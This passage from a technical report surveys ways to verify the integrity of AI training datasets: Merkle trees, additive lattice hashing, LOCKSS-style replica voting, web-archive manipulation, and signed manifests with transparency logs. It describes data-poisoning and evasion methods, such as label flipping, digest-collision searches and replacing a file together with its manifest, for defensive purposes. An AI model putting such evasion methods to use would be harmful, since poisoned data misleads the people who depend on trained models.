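If someone alters document 6, the four hashes marked with an asterisk change and the other eleven stay the same. Two people who each have a full copy of the data can find the difference by comparing their trees from the top. Their roots differ, so they compare the two hashes below. The left one matches, so documents 1 to 4 are the same in both copies. On the right, h7-8 matches but h5-6 does not, so they compare the hashes of documents 5 and 6 and find that document 6 differs.

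Someone who has only document 6 and the published root can check the document with three more hashes: h5, h7-8 and h1-4. Hashing the document gives h6. Joining h5 and h6 and hashing the result gives h5-6. Repeating this with h7-8 gives h5-8, and then with h1-4 gives a root. If it equals the published root, this is the document that the publisher hashed. An attacker cannot invent three hashes that make a different document produce the published root, because that would require a collision in SHA-256.

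The proof grows very slowly with the size of the corpus, because each additional level of the Merkle tree doubles the number of documents it can hold. For the 2.14 billion pages, 31 hashes are enough, or 992 bytes. If two full copies differed in 250 pages, their owners could find them all with fewer than 16,000 comparisons. But they would first have to build both trees, which means reading and hashing every page.

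The publisher also has to decide what each hash at the bottom of the tree covers. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes a tree for a dataset of traffic recordings in which each bottom hash covers the recording's identifier, its label, and the digests of the sound file and of the features computed from it. Relabelling a single truck as a car therefore changes the root. The training program compares the root with the signed value before it loads any data, and stops if they differ. If the tree covered only the sound files, the new label would not change the root. Image-text datasets have the same weakness when their publishers hash only the pictures, because someone who stole the address list could rewrite the captions without changing any digest.

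### Digests that add up

A Merkle root depends on the order of the documents. Training programs usually shuffle their data and often mix several datasets, so the documents arrive in a different order from the one the publisher hashed. Removing a document near the beginning also shifts all the later ones into new pairs, which means rebuilding most of the tree.

Lattice hashing avoids both problems by adding the digests together. A program turns each item into a row of numbers and adds the rows column by column, discarding anything that carries over. Here is an example with three columns of two digits each, where real systems use more and larger ones:

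| Item | Digest |
|---|---|
| A | 17, 82, 45 |
| B | 90, 30, 61 |
| C | 08, 55, 12 |
| All three | 15, 67, 18 |

In the first column, 17 + 90 + 08 is 115, and dropping the hundred leaves 15. The total is the same whatever order the rows are added in. To remove B, the publisher subtracts its row and gets 25, 37, 57, which is also the sum of A and C. Updating a dataset of a billion items therefore takes only as much computation as hashing the items that changed. But the total does not show which item is wrong, so a publisher may want to keep the individual digests too.

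Adding digests together also helps attackers. Someone who can replace many items at once can prepare millions of slightly different versions of each, then search for a combination whose digests add up to the original total. Cryptographers have known a fast way to do this since 2002. With a 512-bit total and a million replaced items, the search takes about 2^45 steps by a rough calculation, which is within reach of ordinary hardware. Finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2^128. Much longer totals prevent this attack.

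Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, checks data as it loads into a graphics processor (GPU). It uses lattice hashing with 512-bit totals. The dataset's provider hashes every item, adds up the digests and signs the total. During training, Sentry hashes each batch on the GPU before the program crops or rotates the images. It keeps a separate running total for each provider, so it can verify a shuffled mixture of datasets. After the last batch, it compares its totals with the signed ones. Because Sentry hashes exactly the data that the GPU receives, an intruder cannot evade the check by altering the stored copy and later restoring it.

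Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation GPU, with a conventional program running on a 64-core CPU. Sentry hashed and verified datasets up to 180 times faster. Loading and preparing the data, including verification, was at most 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text. With the smallest batches of images, verification took 41% of the total time on the CPU. Eliminating it would have made the process only 1.7 times faster, so most of the 27-fold gain must come from moving other work, such as resizing, to the GPU.

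Both test datasets are tiny by current standards. One was CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels fill about 154 megabytes, a sixth of an average Common Crawl file. The other was 40,000 short texts from HellaSwag, a language benchmark. Hashing speed should be similar for larger datasets, because each item is hashed independently. Reading the items from storage may be harder at that scale, and it already took up to 84% of the total time in these tests.

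The timing of the final comparison is a bigger problem at scale. Training on CIFAR-10 usually takes many passes through the data, and the first comparison comes after a few seconds. Developers of large language models often use most of their text only once, so the comparison would come after they had finished training and spent the money. They could avoid this by giving each shard its own signed total and checking it before training on that shard.

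### Sampling or hashing everything

Checking a random sample saves archives a lot of work and detects some kinds of damage almost as well as a full check. If k of N documents have changed and an archive checks n at random, the chance of missing every changed document is about (1 − k/N)^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, n has to be about 3N/k. The table applies this to a billion documents and uses an exact calculation where the approximation fails.

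| Altered documents | Random documents to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 million |
| 250 | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 3 million |
| 500,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 million (1%) | 300 |

If a carelessly written script corrupts 1% of a corpus, a check of 300 documents will reveal the damage. The rows for 250 and 500,000 match the sizes of the gibberish and agent attacks.

These figures assume a digest for every document. With only one digest per file, samples have to consist of whole files, and an attacker could put all 250 altered pages into one of the 100,000 files of a crawl. Sampling 1.2% of the files would then have a 1.2% chance of finding them. A 95% chance would require hashing 95% of the files, and hashing all of them would take little more work.

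Hashing all the files is cheap. Garnett and colleagues calculated that a four-core machine could compute MD5 digests for 20 terabytes in about 30 hours, using $10 of rented computing time. At that rate, a 100-terabyte corpus would take about six days and cost $50. Gan and Ghodsi report that a conventional processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest speed, about 330 megabytes a second, 100 terabytes would take three and a half days. Because each file can be hashed independently, a hundred parallel processes could finish in under an hour if the storage could supply 33 gigabytes a second.

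Some web archives have routinely run fixity checks for years. Jackson reports that the UK Web Archive kept three copies of 56 terabytes of data, about 170 terabytes in all, and checked every block once every three weeks. This required an average speed of only 94 megabytes a second across the whole cluster.

A company that can afford to train a large model can also afford the computation for fixity checks, but access to the data can be an obstacle. APTrust leaves its cold storage unchecked, and downloading 100 terabytes to hash them takes about 22 hours on a fully used 10-gigabit line. A training program, however, has to read its data anyway and can hash it at the same time. The most common obstacle is that developers have no digest from the time of collection to compare with.

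### Which corpora come with hashes

Common Crawl has no manifest for its WARC files, but each captured page in them has a SHA-1 digest, which also appears in the crawl's public index. The digest helps detect accidental changes, but SHA-1 has been unsafe against deliberate collisions since 2017. The digest also doesn't cover text later extracted from the page.

Zenodo, a repository for research data, shows an MD5 value next to every file, and Hugging Face records a SHA-256 digest for each large file it hosts. Users can compare a downloaded file with these values to detect errors in the download, but not changes made before the upload. If the host allows the owner to replace the file, users have to record the digest or the exact version themselves.

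DataComp, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image addresses, includes a SHA-256 digest for every image. The six image datasets whose maintainers responded to Carlini and colleagues also include these digests.

Published hashes protect users only if their software compares them with the downloaded files. Hugging Face's standard download library, "datasets", skipped this check by default in versions up to 2025, though users could turn it on. Img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image datasets, computed a SHA-256 hash of each picture by default but compared it with the published one only if the user named the column containing the hashes. A user who kept the default settings would therefore have received no warning that a picture had been replaced, even if the dataset included a hash for every picture.

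Turning the comparison on can exclude much of a dataset. In April 2022, a strict check of LAION-400M would have rejected the 175 million pictures that Carlini and colleagues counted as changed, or about 43% of the dataset.

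## Independent copies that check one another

A digest can't restore a damaged file, and an intruder who replaces the file may replace the digest too. Archives deal with both problems by placing complete copies, called replicas, with several custodians who regularly compare them.

Two replicas are not enough if nobody trusts the stored digest, because when they differ there is no way to tell which one is damaged. Three replicas allow a majority vote. LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four, since one may well be offline when it is needed.

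LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is open-source preservation software from Stanford University Libraries. Libraries began testing it in 1999, and about 50 were doing so by 2003. They rent online journals from publishers and worried about losing them when a subscription ended or a publisher closed. Each library runs its own cheap computer, called a peer, which collects the journals from the publisher's website. The peers then check their copies against one another through a voting system, which Maniatis, Rosenthal and others redesigned in 2003.

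### How a poll works

Peers vote on one year of a journal at a time. The steps below follow *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) and use the settings from its simulations.

1. About every three months, at a random time, a peer starts a poll on its own copy. It invites 20 peers, chosen at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with.
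2. Each peer that accepts reads its copy again, hashes it together with fresh random input, and sends back the result as its vote.
3. The peer that started the poll repeats each voter's calculation on its own copy and counts how many votes agree. It needs at least ten valid votes. If it gets fewer, it starts another poll.

The random input prevents voters from reusing old answers. Otherwise, a peer whose copy of "hello" had decayed could keep sending 2cf24dba, the digest it computed years ago. CLOCKSS, a journal archive run jointly by libraries and publishers, uses a version in which both sides contribute a new random number to each poll. The voter joins the two numbers to the content of each file before hashing, so every poll requires a different answer, which a peer can compute only by reading the whole file.

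If all 20 peers vote, there are three possible outcomes:

| Votes that agree | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 20 | Clear win | The peer keeps its copy and schedules the next poll. |
| 0 to 3 | Clear loss | The peer fetches a copy from a voter that disagreed, checks that it matches that voter's vote, and counts again. |
| 4 to 16 | Split vote | The peer raises an alarm, and library staff compare the copies and look for the cause. |

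A split vote is suspicious because disk errors damage each copy differently, so nearly all voters should agree with the copy being checked or, if it has decayed, nearly all should disagree. If seven voters out of 20 disagree, several peers may hold the same altered version, which random decay would hardly ever produce. A split can also have an innocent cause, such as machines still collecting the content. CLOCKSS found complete agreement in the overwhelming majority of a sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, and thought that unfinished collection explained most of the others.

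Attackers could win polls by filling a peer's list with accomplices. To make this harder, a peer drops ten of the voters from its list after each successful poll. It adds some peers that voters have nominated, but only those that have voted correctly in a poll where their votes didn't count. It also adds some "friends", peers at institutions that its operator knows.

LOCKSS is deliberately slow. Attackers can change a peer's copy only when that peer starts a poll, and they cannot make it start one sooner. Votes and invitations also require extra computation that serves no other purpose, so maintaining thousands of false identities takes a lot of computing power. In the simulations, hashing a journal takes two minutes, but a poll with 20 voters takes the peer that starts it about six hours of computing. Libraries can accept this slowness because a preserved journal never needs to change quickly,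 and a slow attack gives staff time to respond to an alarm.

The design also avoids long-lived secret keys. Publishers could sign their journals and libraries could check the signatures, but the keys would have to stay secret for decades. Maniatis and colleagues expected such keys to leak eventually, and recovering from a leak is very difficult. Keeping many copies protects a journal but makes a secret key easier to steal. LOCKSS peers therefore encrypt their messages with temporary keys, which they discard after each poll.

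### Simulated attacks

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers that all held the same journal. At the start, attackers took over between 1% and 40% of the peers, as they might by exploiting a software flaw. The attackers had unlimited computing power and knew all the protocol's settings. For up to 20 years, the compromised peers behaved honestly, except that they nominated only one another. Then, for up to 10 more years, they tried to replace the journal with an altered version, voting for it only in polls they could win without setting off an alarm.

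With 20 votes, that means at least 17 hostile voters. If 34% of a peer's list is hostile, the chance that a random sample includes at least 17 hostile voters is about four in a million. At 50% the chance is one in 780, and at 70% it is 11%. This is why the attackers spent years getting onto the lists before they attacked.

The attackers still mostly failed. In runs where peers refreshed 10% of their lists with friends, attackers who started with up to 34% of the peers never corrupted more than half of all copies, the level the researchers counted as irrecoverable damage. At 34%, a reader's chance of getting a bad copy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the initial takeover. Attackers who started with 35% to 40% succeeded in at most 12% of runs. When peers refreshed only 2% of their lists with friends, however, attackers with 40% of the peers succeeded in up to 63%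 of runs.

Even if every copy suffered unnoticed damage once every five years, the average library would see a false alarm only about once every 120 years.

These results depend on some generous assumptions, including that the simulated peers run several independently written versions of the software, so an attacker can't compromise them all through a single flaw. Maniatis and colleagues also did not show that their attackers used the best possible strategy, and they ran each combination of settings only 11 times.

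Attackers can also stop peers from checking their copies and wait for ordinary decay to ruin them. This is called an attrition attack, and the 2003 design resisted it badly. About 50 hostile peers could keep 1,000 honest ones from completing their polls. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005), in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, added several defences:

- A peer ignores most invitations from strangers and from peers that have asked for more votes than they have given. It considers at most one such invitation a day for each journal, apart from strangers that a trusted peer has introduced.
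- Anyone who requests a vote must first do more computation than the request will cause.
- Peers collect votes one at a time over about three months, so they no longer need to find many voters who are free at the same moment.

In simulations of 100 peers over two years, 0.052% of copies were damaged at any given time when there was no attack. A continuous flood of invitations from an attacker with unlimited computing power raised this to 0.062% and made each successful poll take honest peers about 2.5 times as much effort. The most damaging attack, which cut all the peers off from the network for 180 days at a time with 30-day breaks, raised the share of damaged copies to 0.35%.

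### How much a majority is worth

Voting helps only if the replicas are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a dataset has seven replicas, and an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting each one independently. The attacker needs at least four to control a majority. There are 35 ways to choose four replicas out of seven, so the chance of subverting exactly four is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or 0.0188%. The chance of subverting four or more is 0.0194%, or about one in 5,200.

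Now suppose all the replicas run the same software, and there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in it lets the attacker take over all of them at once. The table compares the two cases.

| Replicas | Chance of a subverted majority if independent | Chance with an additional 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Increasing the number of replicas from three to seven makes a subverted majority 37 times less likely if the replicas are independent, but only about 40% less likely if they share a flaw. Adding more replicas that share the flaw would hardly help.

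If the original was already bad when the custodians copied it, all seven replicas are bad, yet every poll ends in a clear win. In an earlier version of the 2003 paper, Maniatis and colleagues treat recent agreement between peers as evidence that content has not changed, but their evidence of authenticity is that many peers obtained the same content independently. If seven libraries each download an article from the publisher, they can expose a publisher that gives one of them a different text, which they couldn't do if they all held copies of one library's download.

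CLOCKSS comes close to having independent operators. According to CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations*, twelve institutions in eight places, from Stanford to Tokyo, each hold a complete copy. Staff at the host institutions can reach only their own machines, except for the LOCKSS team at Stanford, which starts with write access to every new machine. CLOCKSS reports that the team has given up this access at seven of the eleven remote sites.

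 The machine in Tokyo was down for a long time after the Fukushima disaster without impairing the rest of the network.

The software is less independent. All twelve machines run the same LOCKSS program and automatically install new releases within 24 hours. CLOCKSS admits that the person who builds these releases could insert malicious code, and that "it is hard to see any pro-active mitigation".

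### How independent the copies of AI datasets are

The best-known sources of training data have fewer safeguards:

| Collection | Origin of the copies | Operators | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCKSS journals | Several machines collect from the publisher | Twelve institutions | The same everywhere |
| Common Crawl | One crawl | Amazon and Hugging Face host copies that Common Crawl supplies | Two storage systems |
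| A typical Hugging Face dataset | One upload by its owner | Hugging Face | One storage system |
| Wikipedia dumps | One export by the Wikimedia Foundation | Wikimedia and outside mirrors | Each mirror's own |

Common Crawl keeps its main archive on Amazon Web Services and an experimental copy of its April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face. According to the copy's Hugging Face page, Common Crawl does the mirroring itself. Comparing the two copies could reveal damage or tampering at either host after the upload, but not anything that went wrong before then. If the copies differed, the SHA-1 digests in the crawl's index could help show which was right, but those also come from Common Crawl.

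Datasets on Hugging Face do not appear to have an organised network of outside replicas. People who downloaded a dataset earlier have copies, but nobody regularly compares them. A second upload under another account has a different owner, but an intruder in Hugging Face's storage could reach both copies.

Wikipedia has had outside mirrors for years. Jarry1250 (2012) reported in *On the indestructibility of Wikimedia content* that organisations in Brazil, the Czech Republic and the United States each kept at least five monthly dumps. Clarkson University now hosts a copy of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page. The page still links to a list of mirrors, but it mentions mirrors only for the older XML dumps, which Wikimedia has deprecated in favour of a new export format. If a dump contains a vandal's edit, every mirror of that dump contains it too.

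Unlike a LOCKSS peer, a mirror that automatically follows its source will replace a good file with an altered one at the next update. CLOCKSS's software contains no code for overwriting or deleting stored files, so that a bug can't do either.

Distributed datasets have the opposite problem. Their users collect copies independently, but at different times. Suppose one group downloaded LAION-400M in November 2021 and six others did so in April 2022, by which time 43% of the pictures had changed. For many of those pictures, the six later copies would outvote the only original. A LOCKSS-style repair would then replace the original with whatever the web address delivered later.

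### Cost, copyright and privacy

One monthly crawl is about as large as the biggest LOCKSS network. LOCKSS says the CLOCKSS archive is over 100 terabytes, and the WARC files that Paris and colleagues released in August 2026 total 93 terabytes. The Common Crawl release for October has a similar number of pages. At $30 a terabyte, disks for one copy of the August crawl would cost about $2,800. Disks for seven copies of Common Crawl's whole archive, at more than 11 petabytes each, would cost about $2.4 million, before servers, electricity and staff. That is a lot of money for a library but not for a large AI company. Custodians could also keep only the extracted text, which is about 7% as large, but then they couldn't check the extraction.

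LOCKSS's extra computation would be a bigger obstacle. Hashing the August crawl at 330 megabytes a second takes 3.3 days. At the ratios in the 2003 simulations, a poll with 20 voters would take a single process a year and a half. A small network of known organisations could avoid this by identifying its members with certificates, as CLOCKSS does, but it would then have to protect the keys. LOCKSS now stores its content in WARC files too, so at least the formats are compatible.

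Copyright shaped LOCKSS from the beginning. Giuli and colleagues write that US law allowed libraries to preserve copyrighted web content only with the owner's permission. Publishers were more willing to let each subscribing library keep its own copy than to let one central archive republish everything, so the designers chose to "trade extra replicas for fewer lawyers". A peer sends a repair only to a peer that has previously shown, by voting correctly, that it had the same content. AI developers could adopt this rule and repair one another's copies without giving data to anyone who never had it. But the libraries had permission from publishers, and nobody could get permission from the owners of two billion web pages.

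Replicas also make personal data harder to remove. If a custodian deletes someone's address from one copy, that copy will be outvoted in the next poll, and the repair will put the address back. The custodians would need to agree on a list of deletions and apply it to every copy.

Comparing digests avoids most of these problems. Several organisations that downloaded the same snapshot could each compute and publish a Merkle root. If the roots matched, the host would have given all of them the same data. They could also deposit manifests in several archives. But a published digest doesn't show that anyone still has the data. A workable compromise would be for many organisations to hold digests while three or four keep full copies. Occasional polls, each using fresh random input, would confirm that the full copies still exist. AI companies that already have old crawls could take part without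 sending any text, but they may be reluctant because a correct vote is evidence that they have the data.

### Public web archives as witnesses

When a page in a training set is in dispute, a public web archive may have an independent copy to compare it with. Freilich and Kesselheim used the Internet Archive this way to find altered government datasets. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds more than 900 billion pages, and its operators do not help produce Common Crawl's releases.

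Website owners can manipulate what such archives show. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, by having them save pages the researchers controlled. In all eight, a website's owner could make the archived page look different from what ordinary visitors saw. In seven, the owner could also change how the archived page looked after it was captured. Most archives keep the scripts in old pages running so that maps and menus still work, and those scripts can change what appears on the screen. Megalodon, one of the eight, fixed part of the problem during the study.

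An archive's fixity checks might not detect the later changes, because the stored files can stay the same while the displayed page changes. Hashing the displayed page is unreliable too, since its hash can vary for harmless reasons. For training data, false captures are probably the more serious problem. Programs that extract text from WARC files read the stored response, so a script that later changes the display doesn't affect them. But if a website gives an archive's crawler a false page, the stored copy itself is false. Both problems can mislead an investigator who opens an archived page in a browser.

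The attacker usually has to control the website, but Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which expired domains gave outsiders control over individual snapshots in the Internet Archive. Someone who buys an expired domain to poison a dataset might therefore also be able to change some of the older evidence against them.

Archive.today was the only archive of the eight that resisted changes after capture, because it removes all scripts from the pages it saves. However, its operator later altered some of those pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how Wikipedia editors found evidence in February 2026 that the operator, who was attacking a blogger, had replaced one of their own aliases in archived pages with the blogger's name. Heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* also reports the alterations.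 Within two days the editors decided to remove English Wikipedia's almost 700,000 links to the site. The main objection was that many of the sources had no other archived copy, which also means nobody can check archive.today's versions against a second one.

Investigators should therefore look for captures made before the suspected change by at least two archives with different operators. If the captures match, it is unlikely that either operator has altered them. However, they would also match if the website had recognised both crawlers and given them the same false page.

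## Signatures, timestamps and public logs

An attacker who can replace both a dataset and its stored digest can pass every fixity check. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested this with a small Python tool that saves a manifest, including a SHA-256 digest, next to each machine-learning model. The tool reported a mismatch when Dhekne changed only the file or only the digest, but accepted the new pair when Dhekne replaced the file and manifest together. These tests used simple Python objects in place of trained models, but a dataset stored in the same folder as its manifest has the same weakness.

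It helps to keep the digests somewhere else, as Carlini and colleagues did with their own backup of the hashes for several image datasets. But users have to find the backup and decide whether to trust the people who keep it. A signature lets them check a manifest no matter where they got it.

### What signatures and timestamps add

A digital signature uses two related keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. A program computes the signature from the manifest and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. If an attacker changes a single character of the manifest, the check fails, and the attacker can't compute a valid new signature without the private key.

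Dhekne's tool offers a simpler method, in which the publisher and the user share one secret key. With this method turned on, the tool rejected an unauthenticated replacement and one made with an unknown key, but it accepted a forgery made with the shared key. A public dataset may have thousands of users, and if they all had the key, any of them could forge a release. A key pair avoids this problem because it lets users check signatures without being able to make them.

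The tool also accepted an outdated file together with its old, valid manifest. Ordinary signatures don't prevent this either. If a publisher finds poisoned pages in version 1 of a dataset and releases version 2, an attacker who controls a download server can keep delivering version 1, and its signature will still be valid.

Users also need to know whose key they are using. Usually a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs a statement linking a name to a public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. A valid signature then means that nobody has changed the files since they were signed. Publishers should sign as early as possible, because a signature made only at publication also covers any changes an insider made before then.

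The Coalition recommends signing one manifest for the whole collection. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could leave some out or mix in files from an older release, and every signature would remain valid.

A signature doesn't reliably show when the publisher made it, because the date comes from the publisher's own computer, where the publisher can change the clock. To get a reliable date, the publisher sends a digest to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs both and sends them back without seeing the data. The signed timestamp shows that data with this digest existed no later than the stated time.

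If critics accused an AI company of quietly removing documents from a corpus after a complaint in June, a March timestamp on the corpus's Merkle root would show that the version the company now presents existed before the complaint. But the company could have timestamped several versions in March and later presented whichever looked best. The timestamp also doesn't show which version the company trained on.

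### A dataset release with a public log

A dishonest publisher can sign two different manifests under the same version number and send them to different customers, who will each find a valid signature. A transparency log makes it possible to discover this. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. Chrome, for example, rejects new certificates from public authorities unless they come with evidence that they were submitted to public logs.

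Suppose a publisher wants to release a list of 400 million image addresses with captions:

1. The publisher hashes each address together with its caption and the digest of its picture, and combines the results into a Merkle root.
2. The publisher writes a short manifest with the dataset's name, version number, number of items and root, and signs it.
3. The log's operator adds the signed manifest to the log, which is itself a Merkle tree. The operator signs and publishes the log's new root, along with the time and the number of entries.
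4. A downloader's software checks the publisher's signature and recomputes the dataset's root from the list. It then asks for proof that the manifest is in the log. If the log has a million entries, the proof consists of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
5. The software downloads the pictures and compares each one with its digest in the list.

Suppose the publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's key, prepares a second version 1.0 for one customer, with 1,000 captions changed, so its list has a different root. If the manifest for this second version isn't in the log, the customer's software rejects it. If the manifest is in the log, the customer's checks all pass, but anyone who reads the log can see that version 1.0 has two roots.

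Someone has to check the public log. A monitor is a program that does this by downloading every new entry and looking for conflicts, such as two roots for the same name and version. Publishers should run monitors themselves, because only they can recognise an entry in their name that they didn't make.

The log's operator could also cheat by deleting or changing an entry. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. In the notation of the earlier tree diagram, yesterday's root was h1-4, and today's root is the hash of h1-4 and h5-8 together. The operator gives the monitor h5-8, and the monitor joins it to yesterday's root and hashes the result. If this produces today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. An operator who had altered entry 3 couldn't find a value for h5-8 that produced today's root.

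An operator could get around this check by keeping two complete logs and always showing one to the customer and the other to everyone else. The customer and the monitors can detect this only by comparing the roots they have seen. Some logs therefore ask independent organisations, called witnesses, to countersign each new root, and users' software accepts only roots with enough countersignatures.

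Carlini and colleagues proposed public logs of this kind for the addresses, captions and hashes in image datasets, and something similar for snapshots and for the programs that download datasets. They didn't build or test such a log. Their more immediate proposal, to add hashes to the address lists, assumes that a dataset's maintainers are honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. A log would expose a maintainer who gave different lists to different users, and it could help people find wrong captions and expired addresses, but it wouldn't stop a maintainer from giving everyone the same poisoned list.

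### Schemes for machine learning

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft, takes a system for authenticating news photos and videos and adapts it to machine learning. In the adapted version, called VAMP, a dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, signs a manifest and uploads it to a service. The service records the manifest in a ledger and returns a receipt that lets users confirm the entry without contacting the ledger. The ledger also preserves the order in which manifests arrived, which makes them harder to backdate.

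Training data is harder to check than a video because training programs divide it into small batches. A developer who wants to verify each batch during training needs a separate set of hashes for every batch size they might try. Sentry, which checks data on the graphics processor, avoids this by hashing each item separately. Stokes and colleagues implemented VAMP as a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud but report no tests on datasets.

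The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records about photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends one signed record for a dataset stored in a single file. For a dataset with many files, it recommends a top-level record that lists the address and hash of each file. It also suggests separate records for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker could do harm by reordering items or moving them between these sets.

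Such a list can become unwieldy. The guidance mentions datasets with trillions of items, and the hashes for one trillion items would take up 32 terabytes. A signed Merkle root would take up 32 bytes, and users could recompute the other hashes from the data. The example in the guidance has only three video files, one for each part of the dataset.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign files without having to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a new key. The publisher's software signs the files and discards the key, and a public log records the signature. The time in the log shows that the certificate was still valid when the files were signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a tool that signs AI models this way with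 a single command. To verify a model, the user has to name the account and login provider they expect the signer to have used.

Several companies have adopted model signing. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented a common format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which sponsors the format, has also integrated it into Google's Kaggle.

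The basic calculation is the same for a folder of models and a folder of text, but datasets are further behind. *From Model to Trust*, a SciPy conference talk, extended the method to datasets in July 2025. That September, the Coalition for Secure AI still wrote that the method could apply to datasets "once the software components are in place".

*Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme's paper on traffic recordings, combines signatures with a Merkle root that the publisher can place in a public log. It first shows what an attacker could do without these protections. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings, so even a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most 2.7 percentage points. The attack was less subtle than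 0.5% suggests, because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data.

Dahme wrote the code for the defence but reports no measurements of it. A labelling contractor, one of the attackers Dahme considers, could get around it by supplying wrong labels before anyone computes the root.

### Depositing manifests in several archives

Web archivists have tried publishing digests without running a log of their own. One reason was a dispute in April 2018, when the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog or the Internet Archive's copies of it. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) argues that independent records of the pages' digests would have strengthened the Internet Archive's case.

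One program downloads an archived page, computes its digests, publishes them in a manifest and asks several public archives to save the manifest. To check the page later, the program downloads it again and compares its digests with those in the saved manifests. It should ignore any manifest held by the same archive as the page, since someone who altered the page there could also have altered the manifest.

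In the Atomic design, each page has its own manifest. The Block design combines many manifests into one compressed file, called a block, which also contains the hash of the previous block. Anyone who changed an old block would therefore have to change all the later ones too. Aturban and colleagues tested both designs on 1,000 pages from the Internet Archive:

| | Atomic | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests per file | 1 | 100 |
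| Archives used | 4 | 2 |
| Deposits needed for 1,000 pages | 4,000 | 20 |
| Total size of the files | 1.16 MB | 0.18 MB |
| Average time per deposit, by archive | 0.9 to 33.8 seconds | 1.4 to 4.8 seconds |
| Average time to verify a page | 6.65 seconds | 1.49 seconds |

The Atomic design is slower because the program has to fetch copies of each page's manifest from several archives, but people can still find the manifests there if the researchers' own server disappears.

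All 1,000 pages matched their manifests, so the experiment measured speed but not how well the system detects tampering. The digests covered only each page's main HTML file, so the system would miss an altered picture. The archives were also not built for this use. WebCite blocked the researchers after 100 requests, and Perma.cc normally allows ten free deposits a month. The operator of a third archive, archive.is (also known as archive.today), later altered saved pages, which is a good reason to use several archives.

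Checking the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 Common Crawl one at a time would take about 100 years at the Block design's speed. A dataset publisher could instead deposit a 3.2-megabyte manifest of the crawl's 100,000 files. This would fit easily into one deposit, since the Internet Archive accepted files of up to 800 megabytes when Aturban and colleagues tested it. Each archive also records when it saved the manifest, which gives users a rough timestamp. Unlike a transparency log, this method gives users no complete list of a publisher's manifests, so a second manifest for the same version could go unnoticed.

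### Stolen keys, bad data and old algorithms

A thief with a publisher's private key can sign any dataset and give the signature an old date. Once the theft becomes known, users can no longer tell from the signatures alone which releases are genuine. Timestamps and logs help because a signature they recorded before the theft is still credible. Sigstore's keys expire too quickly to be worth stealing later, but an attacker can take over the publisher's account instead. If someone is monitoring the log, the publisher may then find the forged release there.

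Signatures also don't protect against bad data. A publisher who unknowingly includes 250 poisoned documents in a dataset will still produce a valid signature for it. C2PA says its specifications should establish only whether provenance data is valid and belongs to the file, not whether it is "good" or "bad". C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that this still creates accountability, because users can stop trusting a signer who has made false claims. That may work for a company with a reputation to lose. But if Common Crawl signed a crawl, it could only vouch for what its crawler had received, and the people who wrote the two billion pages would remain unaccountable.

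As Dahme points out, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would also break the most common signature methods, which would let an attacker forge manifests for old datasets. Dahme therefore uses ML-DSA, which the US government standardised in 2024 to resist such computers. No known attack breaks it, but attacks on the underlying mathematical problems may improve. SHA-256 should hold up better, since the best quantum method known would need about 2^128 steps to find a file with a given digest.

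Publishers can protect an old signature by timestamping it again with a newer method before the old method fails. This works only if somebody remembers to do it, perhaps several times over a few decades. Outdated methods can also remain in use, and one sample record in C2PA's guidance still uses SHA-1 as the hash algorithm for a file.

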